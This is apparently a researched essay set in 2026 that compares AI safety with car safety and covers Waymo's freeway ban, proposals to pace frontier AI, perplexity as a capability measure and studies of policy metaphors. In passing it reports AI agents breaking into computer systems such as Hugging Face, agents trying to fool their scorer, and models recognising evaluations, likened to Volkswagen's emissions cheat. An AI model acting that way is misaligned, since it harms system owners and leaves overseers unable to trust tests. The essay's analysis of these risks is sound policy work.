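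This is impressive, although it is the company's own analysis. It is also better evidence about injuries than about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths in 270 million miles, so luck could greatly affect any comparison of deaths.

A good average can also hide a dangerous weakness. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones and that one had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody had been hurt. For the second time that year, it stopped freeway rides in every city where it offered them, but it kept its cars running on ordinary streets. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports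 that the ban will last until Waymo fixes the problems.

California was able to act on near misses and limit only the part of Waymo's service that worried it, freeway driving. But regulators can be too cautious, and delay means more deaths if the machines really are better drivers. The Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* blames safety advocates for the failure of two bills in 2017 that would have created national rules for driverless cars. The bills would also have overridden some state regulation, which is how California restricted Waymo.

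### When a market punishes carelessness

Customers can't punish a company for harm they don't know about. Uber's car killed someone on a public road, so the police were bound to investigate. Cruise's regulators struggled to get the full story, and Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* says Waymo is so far the only robotaxi company that publishes enough detail for a fair comparison with human drivers. AI incidents are easier to miss. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of the cases where Claude broke into real computer systems.

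People also need to know whom to blame. For decades they mostly blamed drivers for crashes, so carmakers had little reason to compete on safety. Kahane estimates that safety technology prevented only 0.4% of occupant deaths in 1960, more than half a century after cars went on sale. Blaming drivers may have protected Tesla too. In 2024 NHTSA linked misuse of Tesla's Autopilot system to at least 13 fatal crashes, but Autopilot requires a human to stay alert, so Tesla could point to the driver. That will be harder with the robotaxis Tesla now runs itself. Blame can also be hard to assign when the source of the harm is unknown. A number plate helps people trace a car after a hit-and-run, but a computer virus written with AI has no equivalent to show where it came from.

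Even when everyone knows who is responsible, enough people have to survive to do something about it. Passengers who no longer trusted Cruise could take a Waymo. Markets should therefore do a reasonable job of discouraging an AI company from selling a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but they can't discourage it from causing a catastrophe that leaves no customers.

### What AI can borrow from cars

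Safety standards carry over well where engineers already understand the problem. A government could require labs to isolate dangerous tests from the internet, protect their models from theft and keep their monitoring switched on. Safety improvements can also reach users faster in AI than in cars, because a company can update a model that it runs on its own servers for everyone at once. By contrast, electronic stability control, which helps a skidding driver to stay on course, was in every new American car by 2012, but only a fifth of the cars on the road had it. A company loses this advantage once it lets people download a model, since it can't recall the copies.

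AI regulators can also record what goes wrong, as car regulators do. NHTSA has logged every fatal US crash since 1975, and California's order against Waymo shows the value of recording near misses too. Liability works for cases like Uber's, where the victim is known and the company can pay, but it wouldn't work for extinction.

Independent tests are harder to carry over, because an AI system may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Volkswagen similarly programmed millions of diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and cut their pollution only during them. Researchers outside the company uncovered the deception by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. AI evaluators will likewise need to observe models doing realistic work. But a capable AI system could invent new tricks, whereas Volkswagen's software followed a fixed one that its engineers had written.

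AI developers can't learn which safety features work the way car engineers did. In 2004 NHTSA still couldn't evaluate curtain airbags, which were already on sale, because the cars that had them had not yet been in enough crashes. Between 1960 and 2012, more than 1.7 million people died in American cars and light trucks, and much of the knowledge that saved another 613,501 people came from studying crashes like theirs. Nobody can collect records like these for superintelligence if its first failure would leave no chance to try again.

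Engineers also learn by crashing cars with only dummies inside. AI labs can rehearse with weaker models, as Carlsmith suggests, but they will need to contain the tests better than OpenAI did in July.

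## What would a brake or a speed limit for AI be in practice?

Amodei wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay about understanding the inner workings of AI models. He thought the forces behind AI progress were too strong for anyone to halt, but that people could still choose the order in which they built things, what they used them for and how they introduced them to society.

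In September 2026 Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* asked the industry to slow down, for two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei thinks that a swarm of agents with the same faults but greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a large forecast to draw from one incident, though Cotra, who helped investigate it, was also alarmed.

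Amodei saw little sense in the pause that Bengio and others requested in 2023, because he didn't know what anyone would do with the extra time. Studying alignment on the models of that period, he says, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers have something to study, and he believes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Krueger criticised people who wanted to wait until better models made a pause more useful. Amodei's position is roughly that this time has come. He still thinks that stopping is impossible and undesirable, but slowing down may be possible.

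### Who would press the pedal?

The best-known request for a brake is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The signatories wanted a brake built but left open when to use it. OpenAI backed the letter in a statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, which said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

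Mowshowitz reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, used a car to explain the difference between pausing and pacing AI. Pausing means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means holding off on bolting a rocket engine to the back of the car and going from 65 miles per hour to 10,000, at least until somebody can turn the engine off. On this reading, pacing could leave AI progress as fast as it has ever been and would only prevent it from becoming far faster.

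The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants much more than that. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group, which became known for *AI 2027*, a grim scenario published in 2025. Its new proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who produced an interview with Kokotajlo, describe the aim as replacing a breakneck race with about a decade of slower development that outsiders can observe. The plan would require the United States and China to cooperate. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, arguing that people who want the benefits of AI must first avoid its risks.

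Amodei's essay of 30 November turns his September plan into five principles for a federal law. Michael Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises them. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- A company would assess the risks whenever it began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government testers, or private ones with a licence, could block a model's release and even its training.
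- Outside evaluators would work inside the labs with much the same access as employees.
- A lab would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. This is the "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.
- Beyond certain levels of capability, a lab could not train or deploy a model without matching improvements in safety and security.

The last principle could slow the labs in two ways. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei would accept a limit on the computing power that labs spend on research, but prefers to block models that lack adequate safeguards. A limit on computing power slows careful and careless labs alike. Under the rule Amodei prefers, a lab could proceed once its safeguards were ready, so working on safety would be the quickest way forward. He suggests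 that Congress let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted.

OpenAI published its own plan on the same day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, want frontier labs to agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI may become. A lab would need safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and as people became more capable. Altman and Brockman want a limit even on AI that does what its makers intend, because something vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They would rather never build superintelligence than give up that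 control.

| Proposal | What it would do | Who would press the pedal |
|---|---|---|
| Employee letter, July | Develop the means to slow down | Nobody yet |
| AI 2040: Plan A, July | Delay superintelligence until 2040 | The US and Chinese governments |
| Amodei's law, November | Make labs wait, and block models without adequate safeguards | The US government and licensed testers |
| Anthropic's own steps, November | A 14-day wait, and a later start on the next model | Anthropic |
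| OpenAI's limits, November | Cap how far AI may exceed people | The labs, by agreement |

None of these proposals gives the public direct control of the brake, although voters could influence two of the governments involved, to very different degrees. OpenAI's plan leaves control with the companies whose speed is the problem. Those companies may not be free to brake together, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei conceded in September that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

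### What a compulsory wait would do

Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. His own company, Anthropic, has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). During the 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research that makes later models more capable. The company may lengthen the wait over time.

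A hypothetical example shows what difference the length of a wait makes. Suppose a new model takes six months to build its successor, and each successor works twice as fast as the one before. The next generation then takes three months, the one after that six weeks, and so on, so in theory an endless series of models would arrive within a year. Now suppose each model has to wait before it starts, and nobody makes progress in the meantime.

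| Wait before each new model may help | New generations in the first year | New generations in two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit |
| 14 days | 3 | 26 |
| 60 days | 1 | 6 |
| 90 days | 1 | 4 |

Any wait between generations prevents the explosion, because it limits how often new ones can arrive. But with a 14-day wait, a new generation still arrives about every two weeks in the second year, which is far too fast for METR or anyone else to test each one properly. A 90-day wait leaves about three months between generations.

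The example overstates the rule's effect. Researchers would keep working during the wait with help from older models, so the rule would slow them less than the table suggests. Even without the rule, training runs take time and scarce chips, which would prevent an endless series of them. The rule also limits how often a new model can start helping, but not how much better each model is. This makes it less like a speed limit than like the European law that requires lorry drivers to stop for 45 minutes after four and a half hours of driving, however fast they have been going. A lab that had to wait 90 days might save up its improvements and make a bigger jump.

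It could also be hard to decide which work the rule covers. According to Parekh, Anthropic's staff may use a new model for safety and security research during the 14 days. That is sensible, since the time is meant for safety work. But safety research can also make models more useful, as training on human feedback did, so a lab could break the spirit of the rule without anyone lying about their work.

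### A speed limit needs a speedometer

Enforcing a limit on "significantly more capable" models requires measuring capability. In a car, a speedometer measures how fast the wheels turn. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter on the employee letter who liked the idea of a speed limit for AI but had no idea how to measure it.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed an answer on 22 November. Labs first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts, so a lower score is better. The model reads a text it has never seen and, before each word fragment, gives a probability to every fragment that might come next. The score depends on the probabilities it gave to the fragments that actually came:

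perplexity = (1 ÷ probability of the whole text)^(1 ÷ number of fragments)

If a model gives the three fragments of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64. The model's perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means its average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely fragments. A better model that gave each fragment a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

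OpenAI tests its models on its own private code, which it keeps out of their training. Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, OpenAI's models have gone from being as uncertain as if they were choosing among about 2.7 equally likely fragments to about 2.1. This improvement matters more than its size suggests, because the models could already predict the easy fragments, and much of what they still get wrong takes real understanding to predict. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70.

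In the car analogy, speed is the rate at which pretraining loss falls. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

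Pachocki wants labs to stop at an agreed loss until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reaches a specific milestone. This is closer to a barrier across the road than a speed limit, since a lab could approach it as fast as it liked. "We must establish a stopping point," he told MIT Technology Review, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

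Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December by publishing the losses of Anthropic's models and explaining why he doubted the measure. After pretraining, labs use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well and can make it much more capable without improving its loss. The Rupture Brief reports his best example, which compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. They score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, but a cap on loss would have treated them the same because both have a loss of about 0.904.

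Kaplan also fears that labs under such a cap would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". That seems right, because a model rewarded for high scores can learn to fool the scorer, as OpenAI's agents tried to do in July.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under the cap. Among models that anyone can download, he found that capabilities at a given perplexity still rose about 52% as fast as those of the best such models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held at the frontier, which he says is far from certain, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress. That would be a substantial achievement for people who only want to slow AI down, but a serious flaw for those who want the cap to stop it.

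The score also depends on how a model divides text into fragments, as O'Shei (2026) points out in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 80, but one divides it into 100 fragments and the other into 80. Their average losses per fragment are 0.8 and 1.0, a bigger difference than the one between GPT-4 and OpenAI's mathematician. Labs could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead. They would also need to use the same text, since one lab's private code may be easier to predict than another's. Neither change would resolve O'Shei's other objection, that no one can tell from a loss what an agent will do once it has access to other people's computers.

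Perplexity can reflect efficiency gains that counting chips or electricity would miss. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks it is a much better guide than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. If a lab found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the chips, the improvement would go unnoticed under a limit on chips, but the lab's next model would have a lower perplexity.

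The main alternative is to test what finished models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one number, so it captures gains from reinforcement learning that perplexity misses. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, that is about four months' progress. If Anthropic's internal index uses a similar scale, the gap between GPT-4o and o1 represents about 13 months' progress.

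An index of this kind has its own problems as a legal limit because labs can train models to do well on its tests, and the tests stop being informative once the best models pass nearly all of them. An evaluator also needs a finished model to test, whereas a lab can track the loss during training and stop partway.

The available measures of speed also differ. OpenAI's loss was falling seven times as fast as before, while METR's central estimate for Anthropic was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast. Both could be correct, because they cover different companies and nobody knows how much capability a given fall in loss produces. A legislator who wanted to restore the pace of 2025 would still have to choose one measure, and that choice would greatly affect how much of a slowdown the law required.

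### A brake that held for 19 days

The US government has already used something like a brake. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the technology that companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare described the episode in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* gives 9 July as the date of the public release.

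The order is good evidence that governments aren't always too slow. The Commerce Department needed no new law, and Anthropic complied. As a model for pacing, though, the order has obvious defects. It took finished models away from customers, whereas recursive self-improvement happens inside a lab, before customers see anything. It applied to only one company, so rivals could use the 19 days to catch up. It also came in the same month as an executive order that set up a voluntary system of government access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Drivers need to know the speed limit to obey it, and similarly, a lab that can't predict when the government will step in has little reason to prepare the safeguards that would satisfy it.

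OpenAI has also paused training. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman's statement that the company had to do so after the attack on Hugging Face. Altman and Brockman later wrote that OpenAI had also paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, at a "real competitive cost". Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work and found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. These pauses show that a lab can survive stopping for weeks, but they are weaker evidence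 of whether it would stop for a year.

### How would anyone know?

A lab will slow down more readily if it can see that its rivals have slowed down too. Amodei therefore considers embedded evaluators the key step in his plan. An evaluator with an employee's access could check which models were running on which research jobs and whether a new model had completed its 14-day waiting period. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture already have people inside Anthropic. Karpf's question about who pays such people, and whom they hope to work for next, applies to all of them.

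A limit based on perplexity would also need an outside examiner. At present each lab tests its models on its own code, so nobody can compare the results, and OpenAI's essays name no one who would check them. An evaluator could test every lab's models on the same text, which would have to stay secret because a model trained on it would predict it unusually well. A lab that wanted to stay under a cap would also be tempted to make its model look worse at prediction than it was.

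Verification between the United States and China would probably have to start with equipment. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. Governments could register the chips, inspect the data centres and cap the computing used in any one training run. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests a simpler agreement that limits how many gigawatts of new data centres each country may build. It argues that self-improving AI will need enormous new capacity, so even a crude limit would delay it significantly.

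Satellites can help to check a power cap, but the cap wouldn't account for gains in efficiency or show what existing data centres were doing. Anthropic has cited Cold War agreements on medium-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty between Washington and Moscow could count missiles and watch crews destroy them. AI chips would be harder to inspect, because a chip training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need a way to check what the chips were computing without learning the other side's secrets. Governments have not yet built such a system on the scale of a national industry.

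That is why the employee letter asked for tools before it asked for a slowdown. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, responded with 23 recommendations, two of which concern verification. One is that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare ways for the two countries to check on each other. The other is that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical means together. If Katzke and Futerman are right that the race is a stag hunt, even imperfect checks could be enough.

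Amodei would slow American labs first, without waiting for China, and use tighter export controls on chips to protect their lead, which he puts at no more than six to twelve months. If American labs produce two new generations a year and lose the full 90 days on each, a China that doesn't slow down gains 180 days a year. It would close a six-month lead in about a year and a twelve-month lead in about two. With 60-day waits, the same leads would last about 18 months and three years. These figures are pessimistic because research would continue during the waits. They are close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, which suggests that his plan might work once without China but could not go on for long.

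### Too convenient, or too weak?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain, usually because only large firms can afford to comply. Amodei's draft has some protection against this. It exempts companies well behind the frontier. It would set a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for limits on state rules and for protection from lawsuits.

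A stronger version of Sacks's charge is that if every lab has to slow down by the same amount, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would let labs do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and Anthropic was ahead at the time. But letting the leader keep its lead is also what would make a deal possible, since the leader has the most to lose from slowing down alone and is unlikely to agree to a plan that would make it lose its lead. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% on the morning it announced its delay. Investors may have expected the rules to help the company, or they may have thought a six-week delay was trivial.

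Many people who fear superintelligence make the opposite complaint, that these measures are too weak. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's announcement came amid growing criticism from AI safety advocates it used to count as close allies. Mowshowitz agrees with much of the proposed law but considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". He objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. If he is right, a 90-day wait would do little to prevent a catastrophe. Plan A would take more than a decade, and MIRI thinks the work could take generations.

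In June, Anthropic said it would support a pause only if several well-funded labs in several countries agreed "to stop under the same conditions", Fortune (2026) reported. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't believe this was a genuine call to slow down. Anthropic has since slowed down a little unilaterally, which is evidence against his view. But Parekh notes that Amodei describes the company's steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, so critics can reasonably ask what will happen when a rival pulls ahead.

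There is still a decent case for a weak limit. A 14-day wait forces a lab to record which models it uses for research, and evaluators can learn to check those records while the stakes are low. Lengthening an existing wait is also easier than creating one in an emergency. This works only if someone does lengthen it, and critics can fairly hold Amodei to his own figure of 60 to 90 days.

The industry is far from agreeing on the details. Altman has described to OpenAI's staff three pacing proposals that the industry has discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer to accept one. Parekh recalls that the heads of several large AI companies endorsed Amodei's September essay within hours, that Jensen Huang disagreed, and that Washington then called the idea a hoax.

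Congress may be more receptive from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democratic leaders want an AI bill but that the White House may not welcome it. President Trump could veto a bill that set a speed limit, and Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override the veto. His administration would still have the power it used in June to take a model off the market without such a law.

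## Do metaphors like this change what people support?

A speed limit for AI would need votes in Congress, and metaphors like the foggy mountain road are partly meant to win public support for it. Psychologists have spent more than a decade testing whether a metaphor can change which policies people prefer. They have mostly found small effects, and some careful studies have found none. No known experiment has compared a driving, cliff or brake metaphor for AI with a plain description, so the evidence on whether the car crash analogy persuades people has to come from studies of other metaphors and other messages about AI.

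### The beast and the virus

The best-known experiments are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a paragraph about Addison, an invented city where murders had risen from 330 to more than 500 a year. Half the students read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read the same statistics but with crime described as a virus infecting the city. The students then wrote down what Addison should do, and two coders, who didn't know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement (police, prisons) and social reform (education, jobs). Of those who read about a beast, 74% wanted enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. Most students said the statistics had influenced them most, and only 15 named the metaphor.

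Thibodeau and Boroditsky then made the two versions differ by only one word, "beast" or "virus", and found nearly the same gap among 253 people online. The gap disappeared when people first thought of a synonym for one of those words and then read a report that used neither, so the word had an effect only when it described the crime. The metaphor affected which information people asked to see next when it was the first sentence of the report, but not when it was the last. If that holds for other subjects, Bengio was right to open his Time essay with the mountain road.

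Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported similar results in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), where people chose from a list of policies. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers thought this design had gaps. Nobody had read a version without a metaphor, so it was unclear whether the beast metaphor, the virus metaphor or both had changed people's choices. The rest of the report also contained phrases, such as the city's weakened "defense systems", that could reinforce either metaphor.

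They added a neutral version in which crime was simply "a problem", and removed the phrases that supported the metaphor from half the reports. In four experiments, one Dutch and three American, they found no effect of the metaphor. The largest had 1,026 participants, who ranked five policies and scored a point for each enforcement policy in their top two. The average score was 1.05 when the report called crime a beast, 1.09 when it called crime a virus and 1.10 when it called crime a problem. Reading the report did increase support for enforcement, whatever the wording. In the first American experiment, the average score rose from 0.75 before the report to 1.15 after it.

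Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people's view of one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, had changed. In 2011 people saw these programmes as leaning towards enforcement, but in 2014 a new sample saw them as closer to social reform. After reclassifying the policy, Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined part of Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with a new one of their own and found a gap in the direction they had predicted. Under the old classification, the same data showed a gap in the opposite direction. They also ran an experiment that left out neighbourhood watch and offered only police patrols or better education.

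| Experiment | People | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own suggestions, several metaphorical phrases (2011) | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| Own suggestions, one word (2011) | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| Five policies, reclassified (2015) | 876 | 34.0% | 29.6% |
| Two policies (2015) | 521 | 61.0% | 53.4% |

The two later gaps are less secure than the earlier ones. If the metaphor had no effect, a simple comparison of two groups would still produce gaps this large about 16% and 8% of the time. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's own tests put both just under the usual 5% threshold, but the first test adjusted for things like age and politics, and the second counted how often people's choices matched the metaphor they were given. In 2011 they had described the effect of a metaphor as larger than the difference between Democrats and Republicans, but in the two-policy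 experiment the parties differed by about 22 percentage points and the groups given different metaphors by less than 8.

Metaphors probably do have an effect, at least when people have to come up with a solution themselves. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* also reports one. But campaigners who expect one good metaphor to move a fifth of the public are relying on the first result and ignoring the later ones.

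### A race against the climate

Crime is a poor match for AI because it doesn't involve countries racing one another. Climate change is closer, since it threatens everyone. *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change* (Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau, 2017) tested the word "race" on it. According to The Conversation's *Communicating climate change*, 3,000 Americans read one of three versions of a short fictional news article about cutting carbon emissions, which referred to a war against climate change, a race against it, or the "issue" of climate change.

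The people who read about a war saw more urgency and risk than those who read about a race, and were more willing to conserve energy and resources themselves. The neutral group mostly fell in between, so "race" was the least alarming of the three, which is a problem for anyone who uses it to raise alarm. However, the study can't show how people respond to the idea of an AI race, because the article they read described a race against a shared danger. In the AI race, the racers are trying to beat one another, and the danger comes from their speed.

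*War metaphors in public discourse* (2018), by the same three researchers, found that the effect of a war metaphor can be good or bad and depends heavily on context, so the evidence does not support campaigners calling everything a war.

### What moves opinion about AI

Changing the words used to describe AI seems to affect people's views less than giving them new reasons to worry. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 815 Americans before and after they read seven or eight pages about AI. Some read that nobody understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The human-like wording had little or no effect on whether people feared losing control of AI or trusted safety tests. A separate group of 97 read articles about catastrophic risks,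 and their views shifted substantially. Those articles also used imagery, including a ticking clock and a comparison with nuclear weapons, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the shift came from the arguments rather than the imagery.

The nearest thing to a test of a driving metaphor is a study about vaccines. *Seatbelts and raincoats, or banks and castles* compared literal explanations of vaccines with metaphorical ones, including one about seat belts. Both kinds made people slightly more favourable to vaccines, and neither worked better. But people who read the metaphors wrote longer answers when asked how they would explain vaccines to a friend. The mountain road analogy might likewise give people something to repeat.

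Campaigners who have tested messages about AI are pessimistic about mobilising people with warnings of human extinction, which the cliff in this analogy represents. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested several themes on 1,063 people. Threats to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them, and extinction had the least in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. Bengio's version of the analogy puts the listener's own children in the car, which might make the danger easier to relate to but might also make people more likely to avoid thinking about it.

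The message-testing firm Engagious found that the story of an AI incident persuaded people better than warnings from AI executives. In July and August 2026, it recorded the reactions of focus groups of liberals and conservatives as they listened to a script. In the first round, the script said people should fear catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, which most participants had never heard. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and that many people were horrified.

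This wasn't a controlled experiment, since Engagious also changed other parts of the script, and focus groups are small. Still, the result fits what Hou and colleagues found, and it suggests that people pay more attention to the dangers Bengio can already see than to the catastrophe he thinks may lie ahead. Participants in the first round also supported safety measures, such as government testing and a compulsory off switch, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe, so advocates of those measures may not need to invoke one.

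### How a comparison steers the law

A metaphor can change the law even if it hardly moves the average voter, because a judge or committee may have to decide what a new technology resembles before deciding which rules apply. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, collected 55 analogies for AI in *AI is Like…* (2023), a review for the Institute for Law & AI. He argues that analogies affect how engineers develop a technology, what researchers study, which problems reach politicians, and how courts and legislators respond. He thinks they are unavoidable, but wants people to notice what each one implies.

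American courts provided a clear case in the 1990s, when they decided whether online services were liable for their users' libel. In 1991 a court likened CompuServe to a library, which can't check every book, and found it not liable. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it moderated its message boards, and held that it could be liable. A company that tried to clean up its site was therefore worse off than one that ignored it. The following year, Congress passed a law saying that online services should not be treated as publishers of what their users post.

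The judges also had different facts, and a judge may pick whichever comparison fits a decision already made. But once people accept a comparison, it makes some rules seem natural and others strange. Crash tests, insurance and a speed limit seem reasonable if AI is like a car, but if it is like electricity, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, a speed limit on the people who invent better generators sounds absurd. Hinton was also arguing about which comparison to use when he insisted that regulation was a steering wheel and not a brake.

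The word "race" also has legal consequences. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the story of an arms race with China a central argument against regulating AI in the United States. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," the policy researcher Samm Sacks says in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

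### Can people talk a race into being?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who both study AI at Cambridge, distinguished three dangers: talk of a race, the race itself, and one side's victory. Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing yet, because it makes caution look like a way to lose and turns foreign researchers whose help you need into opponents. It can also start a race, since a government that hears its rival is racing has a reason to join in.

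Something like this happened in the Cold War. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviets had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, but by 1967 the United States had built about a thousand. The mistaken belief in a gap was only one of the reasons for the build-up, but it made it easier to win support.

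In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese government effort to reach superintelligence first and dominate the world with it, and that American insistence on such a race could help produce one. Werner (2024) had similarly warned in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that us-against-them language wins support in Washington but gives China an incentive to join the race. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim about China is the most likely of these to become outdated. Alibaba's plan for superintelligence shows that at least one large Chinese company has the ambition, whatever the government intends.

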